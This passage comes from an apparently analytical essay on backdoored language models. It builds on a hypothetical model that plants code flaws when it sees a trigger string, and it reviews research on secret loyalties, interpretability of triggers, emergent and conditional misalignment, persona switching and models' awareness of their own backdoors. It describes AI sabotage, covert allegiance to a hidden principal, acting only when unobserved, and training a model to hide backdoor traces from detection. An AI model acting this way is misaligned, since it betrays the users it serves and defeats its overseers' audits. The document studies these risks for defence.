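*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studied something closer to a triggered disposition. It trained a model to treat facts as true when they appear in a marked part of the prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those produced by prompting the original model, but they gave way more easily under sustained argument than beliefs trained in without such a condition. Perhaps dispositions that depend on something in the prompt tend to be shallower. However, the comparison models were also trained on many more documents per fact (10,000 rather than a few hundred), which may explain part of the difference.

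Both sets of experiments concern facts. Slocum and colleagues say they did not study planting normative beliefs, or beliefs about what should be done. A disposition to sabotage users might behave differently from a mistaken belief about ovens, since M's post-training directly shaped how it treats people and probably never covered baking.

### An allegiance instead of a reflex

An attacker may want a single string to trigger more than one kind of flaw. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without its operators, auditors or users being told. The principal could be a government, a company or a single executive.

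*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes two ways these loyalties vary. The first is how often they operate. Some are active only after a password, while others have the model constantly watching for opportunities. The second is how much the model decides for itself, which ranges from taking a single fixed action to doing whatever would help the principal most. M's backdoor is narrow in both respects, although M chooses which flaw to write.

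In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon distinguishes a standard backdoor, where the attacker specifies a behaviour and the result is "an executed reflex", from a secret loyalty, where the attacker specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. A model with a secret loyalty then has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise opportunities, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery.

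Suppose an attacker gives a copy of M an allegiance to Corvid, an invented software company. This copy plants flaws in the work of Corvid's competitors, but only when nobody is likely to check. It also recommends Corvid's products a little too warmly and is slow to mention their faults. Its disposition would do much better than M's on three of the tests, because it affects many kinds of task, responds to reasons, and would have to draw on the same abilities that M uses to work out what its users need.

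The other two tests become harder to interpret. When M says it would never plant a flaw, we can attribute this to ignorance. If Corvid's copy says the same, it may also be ignorant, or it may be hiding something it knows. Its statements against sabotage would no longer be good evidence of its values, so researchers would have to rely more on its behavior and on what they can find inside the network.

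Not every loyalty would go this deep. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes three forms of loyalty. A model might promote the principal's interests, work harder on tasks it thinks come from the principal, or just think too highly of the principal. The last could be little more than a habit of praise. The essay also distinguishes caring about the principal's interests as such from caring about something the principal happens to want. If Corvid wanted safer medical software, a model could share that aim without being loyal to Corvid. We could tell the two apart by checking whether the model still pursued safer software after Corvid stopped wanting it.

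So far, researchers have built only narrow loyalties on purpose. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when to act or what to do. Kwon expects that planting a general goal would take more poisoned data than planting a simple backdoor, but is unsure how much more.

If someone did build Corvid's copy, we would need to re-examine its good behaviour. The copy might write sound code for most users because it cares about their security, as M seems to, or because a reputation for careful work keeps it in a position to help Corvid. In the second case, the planted loyalty would explain the careful habits, and a structural account would give us more reason to call the loyalty the model's own than to call its concern for users its own.

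## Where does a backdoor sit inside the network?

The test about shared machinery depends more than the other four on looking inside a model. Researchers have begun to do this with backdoors that are much simpler than M's and make a model change languages, switch to capital letters or write abuse. They trace what happens in the network between the trigger and the response, and some compare it with what happens when the model does the same thing without a trigger.

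### Swapping activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B, a French and English model with 8 billion weights that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which works on each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's running total into a score for every possible next token. The numbers that a part of the model produces are called its activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

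To find out which parts cause a response, researchers copy activations from one run into another, a method called activation patching. They first run the model on an English passage followed by the trigger, which makes it continue in French, and save the activations. Then they replace the trigger with noise or common words, and the model continues in English. Finally, they repeat the second run with one part's activations copied from the first. If the output moves back towards French, that part helps cause the switch. They can also do the reverse, damaging one part while the trigger is present to see whether the model still switches.

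Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the result as a percentage. They take the average score of a set of French words, subtract the average score of a set of English words, and use the difference, D, as their measure:

recovery = (D after the swap − D without the trigger) ÷ (D with the trigger − D without the trigger) × 100

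The median D was about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise in its place. If copying one part's activations raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0 ÷ 6.4, or 62.5%.

Noise can also break the model. In six of ten test cases, it made the model output repeated characters, fragments of code and similar text. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger, and the results for the middle and late layers agreed to within about three percentage points.

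### Turning a backdoor up and down

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to locate a backdoor. They fine-tuned a 24-layer, 355-million-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to write abusive text after a trigger phrase. Then they replaced the activations of one part of the network at a time with that part's average activations over inputs without the trigger.

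The backdoor was weak to begin with. A classifier gave the triggered text an average probability of 0.29 of being toxic. Averaging out a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, and averaging out the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Averaging out parts after the eighth layer hardly changed it. The researchers then replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a much simpler calculation that kept only the two main directions in which their activations varied. By changing the strength of each direction, they could tune the probability between 0.07 and 0.19, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

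The researchers had more control over a three-layer toy model, which had learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones, except after a trigger. With one setting of the simplified first MLP, the model almost stopped following negative words with negative ones, but the trigger still produced negative words, and more strongly than before. The researchers could therefore suppress the ordinary behaviour and keep the triggered one, although the first MLP had contributed to both. This suggests that two dispositions can involve the same part of a network without depending on each other.

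A backdoor's location seems to depend partly on which weights training can change, which has little to do with the model's values. In a further experiment, Lamparth and Reuel kept the weights of one MLP fixed while they poisoned the larger model, and the backdoor was less than half as strong. The backdoor weakened even when the fixed MLP was in layer 13, 16 or 22, where averaging out parts of the finished model had made no significant difference.

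### Borrowed language heads

The three Gaperon models have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, and their makers planted two harmless backdoors in them during pretraining. One string of three Latin words makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use the attention heads that ordinarily track the output language.

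They made two lists of heads for each language, using 1,000 English passages and their translations. For the trigger list, they compared the real trigger with made-up Latin phrases of the same length, and ranked the heads by how much each one's activations from the real trigger raised the probability of a French or German continuation. For the language list, they used no triggers and compared passages that began in French or German with ones that began in English. They kept the top ten heads on each list.

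Between three and six of the ten heads appeared on both lists. The researchers report this overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists together. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French lists shared five heads (5 ÷ 15, or 0.33) and the German lists shared six (6 ÷ 14, or 0.43). Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would usually share none. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created these heads.

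Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers "hijack" existing language components, but their evidence is better for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways of producing it. If so, the trigger and ordinary French both reach these heads, but neither depends on them.

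### A signal that the probes missed

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words matters little, since five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. But scrambling the nine tokens across the words reduced the share of prompts that favoured French from 98% to 12%.

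The signal then passed through the middle layers in a form that the researchers' probes did not detect. The probes distinguished natural French from English at every layer, but in much of this stretch they classified triggered text as English. The signal must still have been there, because damaging the activations at the last trigger position in any layer stopped the switch to French. The final layer's MLP converted the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounted for about 63% of the whole effect.

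Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle stage as a detour through a subspace at right angles to the direction that represents natural French. Their own check casts some doubt on this geometry. They estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16 to 29 the pairs gave such different results that there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. A safer conclusion is that the trigger's signal was present and that classifiers trained on ordinary French did not detect it.

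The two papers mostly describe different stages of processing, so this result conflicts less than it first seems to with the finding that triggers take over the ordinary language machinery. Both find that the model recognises the trigger early. The probes failed most clearly in layers 17 to 26, while the most prominent heads that Lasnier and colleagues found on both French lists are closer to the output, in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues also say that the final layer handles the trigger's signal and natural French alike, and that this confirms the earlier result.

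The papers differ over how much the late attention heads contribute. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the output stage to the last MLP. They found no part between layers 8 and 30 that pushed the output towards French, except the attention heads in layer 17, whose contribution varied widely between prompts. This is consistent with the finding that switching off the shared heads did not disrupt French, but it gives those heads a smaller role than the word "hijack" suggests.

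*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a third paper from the same group, shows that part of a network can reliably detect a trigger while having little effect on the response. The paper breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention heads, the MLP and the running total picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off those in the heads or the MLP hardly changed the output, but switching off selected features in the running total cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Artificially activating one of these running-total features made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

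### Removing one backdoor at a time

If backdoors share machinery, removing one might weaken the rest. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two changed the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence giving a name, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. The Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from pretraining, and the researchers added the others by further training.

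To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on text that contained the trigger but continued normally after it. As a control, they trained the model in the same way on text without any triggers, and all the backdoors survived.

Removing a single backdoor often suppressed others. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitals also disabled the French one, but removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress indirectly, and usually kept working when the researchers removed a backdoor of another kind. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. This agrees with Antoun and colleagues' finding that some features in the same model responded to both language triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare.

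So the backdoors share something, but it may not be what produces the behaviour. All the triggers were three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might just learn to ignore such words. This would explain why removal carried over between behaviours as different as writing German and writing in capitals. It can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form but mostly kept working. The researchers also replaced the words of one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. The researchers had chosen a pair that already affected each other only weakly, so the experiment is limited evidence.

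Bouger and colleagues also measured how each removal changed the model's activations. For example, on prompts containing the French trigger, they compared the changes caused by removing the German backdoor with those caused by removing the French one directly. The more similar the changes were, the less of the French backdoor remained. Across the six models, the overall rank correlation between the difference in changes and the backdoor's remaining success was between about 0.70 and 0.95. The researchers think similar internal changes explain why removal spreads from one backdoor to another, but the causation could partly run the other way. Once a model has stopped answering the French trigger in French, its activations on those prompts will naturally look more like those of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly.

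Removal changed the models' scores on three general tests by at most a little over two points, and usually by much less. So the backdoors seem to have shared something that the models' general abilities didn't need. Someone who thinks of backdoors as foreign to the model could take this as mild support for that view, although a developer can also train away an ordinary habit without making the model worse at general tests.

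### Nerves, muscles and the part in between

A backdoor that makes a model write French has to use whatever the model has for writing French. Finding that the backdoor shares output machinery with the model's ordinary French writing is therefore little evidence either way on whether the backdoor is a bare reflex. Similarly, when a doctor taps a patient's knee, her leg kicks with the same muscles she uses to walk, and nobody infers that the kick is part of her character.

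Finding shared output machinery is only weak evidence that a backdoor is integrated with a model's character. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers would find such machinery in 95% of integrated backdoors and 90% of the others. Someone who was 50% confident that a particular backdoor was integrated should then be about 51% confident after finding it there.

Separate machinery for detecting the trigger is weak evidence that a backdoor doesn't belong to the model. A model needs something specific to recognise a specific string, but M's good habits depend on cues too. For example, M warns users when they build a database query directly from whatever a visitor types, and it may have features that respond only to this pattern. Similarly, an experienced nurse may recognise a particular rash by signs she learned only for that purpose, and her concern for the patient is still her own.

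The processing between detection and output matters more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that disabling the processes a model uses to consider its users' interests would also change the behavior of 60% of integrated backdoors and 5% of others. If researchers saw this change, someone who had thought the backdoor equally likely to be integrated or not should be about 92% confident that it is integrated.

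In the French backdoor, the model assembles the signal, carries it through the middle layers and converts it into French words at the end. No MLP along the way appears to do anything constructive with it. This resembles the early cases in Moore's series, where a scientist moves Plum's arm by stimulating his motor neurons. But switching to French doesn't require a model to weigh anything. M's backdoor has to combine the string with knowledge of the project to choose a flaw that fits, so more must happen in the middle layers. We can't learn what that is from experiments on language switching.

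These experiments also used base models, which developers had not yet post-trained into assistants. Researchers could therefore compare a backdoor with the model's abilities, but the models had no stable assistant character that a backdoor could be part of or separate from. The four 2026 papers share several authors, and all use Gaperon models, which have at most 24 billion weights. Nearly all the triggers were short strings of unusual words. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors take over existing behavioural machinery in the same way or need their own.

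Researchers could identify the activations that lead M to warn users about insecure code in ordinary projects, then look for them when the string is present. The activations might be missing. They might be present but have no effect on the flaw, in which case M would register the danger but be unable to act on it. Or M might use them to choose the flaw. To test for this, the researchers could copy the activations from a card game project, where a flaw would do little harm, into a run on software for an insulin pump. If M then wrote a different flaw, the sabotage would depend on M's grasp of what its users stand to lose. That would mean the backdoor is integrated with M's understanding of its users, though the test wouldn't show whether M's values supported the result.

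The Gaperon experiments suggest how this could go wrong. Damaging the position that carried the French signal stopped the backdoor, but it could also make the model write nonsense. If M stopped warning its users after researchers disabled its backdoor, they would have to check that M could still write sensibly about other things before concluding that the warnings and the backdoor shared anything important. If M kept warning users, the warnings and the backdoor might still use the same parts, since a model may have backups, as the larger Gaperon models seem to have for French. A probe trained to recognise harmful aims in ordinary text might detect nothing in M's middle layers, even if such an aim was there in another form.

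## Does the implanted disposition reach beyond its trigger?

A backdoor sealed off from the rest of M would affect its behavior only when the trigger was present, and then only by producing the planted act. The backdoor would leak if M became a little careless in projects without the trigger. It would have breadth if the trigger also made M lie about test results or advise a user to conceal a data breach. Either finding would suggest that the poisoning did more than add one triggered behavior, and researchers could look for both without knowing where in the network the backdoor is.

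### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call a model misaligned when its aims or conduct conflict with what people want from it. They call this effect emergent misalignment because the training examples contained only bad code.

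To measure the effect, researchers usually ask open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and is reasonably coherent. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, by this standard, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a wider set of 48 were.

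Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that said the code was for teaching. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of character each reply suggests. Someone who supplies insecure code for a class is only being helpful, but someone who slips it in unasked is probably not a competent, ethical assistant. Training on replies of the second kind therefore makes the assistant more like a malicious person.

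Nadaf looked for such a character inside a model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read identical replies after descriptions of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing these differences throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at higher strengths. So the model seems to have had a pattern of activity for reckless speakers before the harmful training. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which suggests that the narrow and broad behaviours depended on some of the same activity.

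The character explanation doesn't fit all of Nadaf's results, however. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on code, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The versions trained on the teaching examples, in which the request was more innocent, gave them more often if anything, at 4.5% to 8.0%.

M learned its implanted behaviour from documents much like those Betley and colleagues used, since both show someone writing flawed code without mentioning the flaws. If M generalised as their model did, the trigger string would change M's advice and honesty as well as its code.

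### Misalignment behind a trigger

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a trigger can confine this broad misalignment. Saxena fine-tuned three models on harmful advice about medicine, sport or finance, and every example included the same unusual formatting instruction. In the main experiments, the training data contained no good advice, so the models could not learn to distinguish good advice from bad by comparing the two. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to eight general questions.

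| Model | Medicine: no trigger / trigger | Sport: no trigger / trigger | Finance: no trigger / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | 0.0 / 22.8 | 2.5 / 25.0 | 16.3 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.2 / 13.0 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 13.8 / 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 1.0 / 12.2 | 2.5 / 26.3 | 6.3 / 32.5 |

The models trained on medical advice almost never gave misaligned answers without the trigger, but with it they gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about medicine. Adding good medical advice without the trigger to the training data made little difference to either rate.

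The models trained on bad financial advice misbehaved even without a trigger, with the Qwen model giving a misaligned answer about one time in six. Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is harder to confine because ideas such as risk and investment appear throughout general knowledge. Whatever the reason, we could no longer describe this model as having a sound character with a fault behind a trigger, because it also behaved worse without the trigger. If the same happened to M, the poisoning would have changed its careful character too.

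The models still gave misaligned answers when their triggers were reworded. Paraphrasing the formatting instruction roughly halved the rate of such answers, from 21.8% to 11.2% or 10.0%. In another experiment, the trigger was an instruction to begin with a phrase about a duck, and other phrases about ducks worked about as well. Saxena concludes that the models respond to what a trigger means. But all the paraphrases mentioned the same formatting tags and all the new phrases contained the word "duck", so the models might have responded to those shared words instead.

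### Backdoors that nobody designed

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways to prevent emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding instructions that make the harmful behaviour seem acceptable. All three could make a model look safe on ordinary questions. But misaligned answers often returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training data, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

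In one test of dilution, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its answers to someone bored on a road trip were harmless, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. So were 4.3% of its answers when the question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry.

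They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, so an auditor who asked only those questions would have passed it. But the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) required the model to write its answers inside a template for Python code. Under the same system prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

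Training on good conversations afterwards reduced misalignment much more. After 10,000 of them, 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400 across the three training runs. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, so the trigger still had a small effect. Most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. M's developer also trained it on clean data after the poisoning, so this result is a reason to expect that M's backdoor weakened somewhat, though M was poisoned during pretraining.

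The third approach, inoculation prompting, tries to change what the bad examples imply about the assistant. Developers give the training examples an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Dubiński and colleagues found that the added instruction could itself become a trigger. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction to do so. When they used the same instruction with the standard questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also lowered the rate for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

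The teaching examples from the original study had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on them looked harmless under ordinary questioning, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately supplied the harmful data but did not set out to create a trigger. The models picked up cues from whatever accompanied the data, such as a code template or a mention of a class. Dubiński and colleagues point out that harmful examples can get into real training data by accident as well as through poisoning, and that good data will normally dilute them. So the accidental copy of M, which learned its flaws from innocent tutorials, is less far-fetched than it might have seemed, and a developer who finds a trigger in a model can't conclude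 that somebody planted it.

Some of the accidental triggers made no sense as reasons for the behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told them to be honest or truthful. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. A person who becomes crueller when asked to be honest isn't responding to it as a request. These triggers look as arbitrary as M's string, even though the behaviour they produce is much more complex than a reflex.

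### Harry Potter and the neighbouring topics

A backdoor can change how a model processes some ordinary inputs even when the model's ordinary behaviour stays clean. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) developed a way to find such traces without knowing the trigger. They train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. They then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups on which the models' activations differ most.

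One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter didn't set it off, and in their tests it never went off without the trigger. But the model's activations also responded, much more weakly, to related prompts. The trigger scored more than 200 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about 6, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Anything above about 1.6 was in the top 5%.

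The researchers also tried to train the model to hide these traces by keeping its activations on other prompts close to those of a clean model. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This suggests that the traces are hard to separate from whatever makes the backdoor work, though the researchers tested only this one backdoor.

The traces could have an innocent explanation and need not be a leak. To distinguish obsession from mere mention, the model has to examine what people write about Harry Potter more closely. It was also trained not to react to near misses, which could have altered its activations on the same topics. Similarly, if Rosa, the hypnotised pharmacist, listened more carefully whenever a customer mentioned boats, we could infer that she was somehow watching for the lighthouse, but not that she wished her customers any harm.

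We would probably learn even less about M from the traces. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method gains little from nearby prompts when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no neighbouring topics. The models they tested all had 7 to 9 billion weights.

### A second character or the same one unmasked?

The models trained on medical advice gave harmful answers on all sorts of subjects when the trigger was present, and almost none when it was absent. We could say that the trigger reveals what such a model is really like, or that it replaces one character with another.

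In an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), a trigger seemed to literally replace a model's usual persona with another. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the training data included a small number of personal details that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Most were harmless individually, and all appeared in one unusual format. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. In the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, although the examples hadn't shown it giving harmful advice.

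Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, describe a similar switch as the activation of a dormant character. They use "character" for a lasting disposition inside the model and "persona" for what it shows at a particular moment. They trained models on 500 malicious replies to requests with a trigger and 500 good replies to the same requests without it. Ratings of the malicious trait rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near their normal level without it. In their terms, the model has a misaligned character even while it behaves well.

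But the training was symmetrical, so we could equally say the model has a good character that goes dormant when the trigger appears. Both dispositions are lasting and in the weights. We need a further reason to call one the model's character and the other a mask, such as that the good disposition operates in a much wider range of circumstances or is connected to the model's other values.

A comment on the essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives a reason to sometimes treat the harmful behaviour as the model's own. Suppose training rewarded an assistant for appearing virtuous, without making it care about being good, and it may turn on people once it gains great power. The commenter argues that such an assistant "was always misaligned", and that only the expression of its personality has changed. This is plausible because the same motives explain how it behaved when it needed people's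 approval and how it behaves now that it doesn't. The copy of M that is loyal to the invented company Corvid could be like this, but the original M is not, because its trigger is a meaningless string, which gives no reason to drop a pretence.

Marks and colleagues describe a way for a model to switch characters without any of them pretending. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, users get a false impression but neither character lies. A simple mechanism that matches patterns in the input, and isn't a character, could do the switching. This fits the accidental triggers well, since such a mechanism could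 easily react to a few familiar words regardless of their meaning.

If M works this way, the sabotage belongs to a second character that shares M's weights, and the careful assistant is no more responsible for it than Alice is for Bob's ignorance. Marks and colleagues also mention the stranger possibility that a model might generate a story in which the assistant is an unwitting sleeper agent, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*. The assistant wouldn't plan or intend its own corruption, which would come from the story rather than from anything in its psychology.

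Not everything a model does has to come from a character, though. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true but calls it incomplete. For example, a model might reason by producing several answers and picking the best. Character affects which answers the model considers and which one it chooses, but much of the machinery for this process has nothing to do with character. M might therefore still consider sound solutions, with the string affecting only which solution it picks. That would be a fault in one step of M's reasoning, with no second character for it to belong to.

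There is more reason to suppose that the string brings out a second character if it changes many kinds of behaviour than if it changes only M's code. Leaks, where the harmful tendency also appears without the string, are evidence against a second character, because it is hard to attribute a tendency to someone else when it affects M's ordinary behaviour. The models trained on financial advice showed both broad changes and leaks, so their harmful tendencies have the strongest claim to be part of their ordinary characters. It is more plausible that the harmful tendencies of the models trained on medical advice belong to a second character.

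Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that narrow and broad misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that training produces the broad kind by default. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as some support for the view that misalignment with a trigger and misalignment without one have separate representations. But misalignment with a trigger can be just as broad as misalignment without one, so the difference between narrow and broad misalignment doesn't show that triggered and untriggered misalignment have separate representations.

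A second owner would also need a reasonably stable character, and the triggered models behave inconsistently. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Hitler persona and asked the model who it was in the unusual format, it gave Hitler's name in 31% of its replies, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The gap was wider under the inoculating instruction, when the models almost always gave the name but only 13% of their other answers were misaligned. A model can evidently claim an identity far more often than it acts on the values that go with it, although some of the questions may give even a villainous persona little chance to show its values.

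Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, give a reason to expect such patchiness. They think harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters, as well as making its usual character worse. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four families of models, the stability of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The models had no triggers, and nobody has shown that a triggered character is equally unstable. If it were, the trigger would bring out one or more poorly defined characters rather than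 a second self with settled aims.

*are we aligning the model or just its mask* suggests that even in ordinary training, inconsistent ratings from human trainers could lead a model to act out noticeably different characters in different contexts. If so, the careful M that users meet may itself be several slightly different assistants, and the saboteur would be another character, unusually different from the rest.

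If the trigger switched M to a different character, it would also be harder to attribute everything that happens in a conversation to the conversation itself. Suppose a user has worked with M all morning and then opens a project that contains the trigger string. M stops protecting the user's security, but it keeps the same friendly tone and can still draw on everything they have discussed. The conversation is continuous and the weights haven't changed. If a second character has taken over, it has the first one's memories and the user's trust, and the user has no way to notice the change.

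## Does the model know of its backdoor, and does it reject it?

A user can't notice when the string changes M's behaviour, and M may not notice either. An agent can't endorse, resist or reject a disposition it can't detect. When Sally wakes up wanting to kill George, the desire surprises her, so she asks whether it fits her values. M may have nothing to be surprised by. Its ordinary conduct gives no sign of the backdoor, and it doesn't remember the flaw it wrote in someone else's project yesterday. Even while writing a flaw, it may believe the code is sound.

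M could know about its backdoor in part. It might suspect that it has one, or know that it sometimes writes flawed code, without knowing the trigger string.

### Asking models about themselves

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether models can describe habits they learned only from examples. The researchers trained models to prefer risky options in made-up choices, without labelling the options as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results after training only a tiny addition to a single layer. A model that had learned to write insecure code acknowledged this in 85% of its answers.

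Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this kind of training often pushes a model's activations in one fixed direction, whatever the input. A push towards risk makes the model both choose risky options and call itself risky, so it can describe itself accurately without having observed anything about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues report that the directions for risk-taking and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. They suspect that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different subjects rather than having a unified self-awareness.

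A backdoor is harder to report because the behaviour is absent when the researcher asks about it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared, and tested whether the models would report having a backdoor. Wang and colleagues repeated this test on a model with 12 billion weights and got much worse results. The backdoor worked almost perfectly on new examples, yet the model did worse on the questions about itself than it had before the backdoor training. So if M agreed that it had a backdoor, we would learn little unless an unpoisoned twin denied having one.

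### Naming the trigger

Models that learn a connection in one direction often can't use it in the other, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. A model trained on examples in which a trigger leads to misbehaviour may therefore be unable to work back from the misbehaviour to the trigger.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to overcome it for five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and another made it write insecure code. The researchers told each poisoned model what a trigger would make it do, gave it a request without the trigger, and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored each of five guesses from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger and kept the best score.

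After poisoning alone, the models scored close to zero. The researchers then reversed the training examples to train the models to reconstruct a request from the response. This barely helped, and even with 200 guesses, two of the models scored only 0.02 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues report that the same technique had worked for Betley's team on larger models with simpler backdoors.

Next they attached each guess to ten requests, counted how often the poisoned model misbehaved, and gave higher rewards to guesses that worked, especially short ones. Scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, and the improvement was sudden for four of the five backdoors. One model first guessed a phrase from the request it was given, then the right word with some nonsense attached, and finally the word alone.

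Shen and colleagues describe this as introspection, but the models could learn from the reward whether each guess worked. Someone can similarly use a food diary to find out what she is allergic to without sensing the allergy. Training on the reversed examples had also given the models practice in writing requests that contained the triggers. So the models did draw on something they had learned, but the researchers had done a lot to make it accessible.

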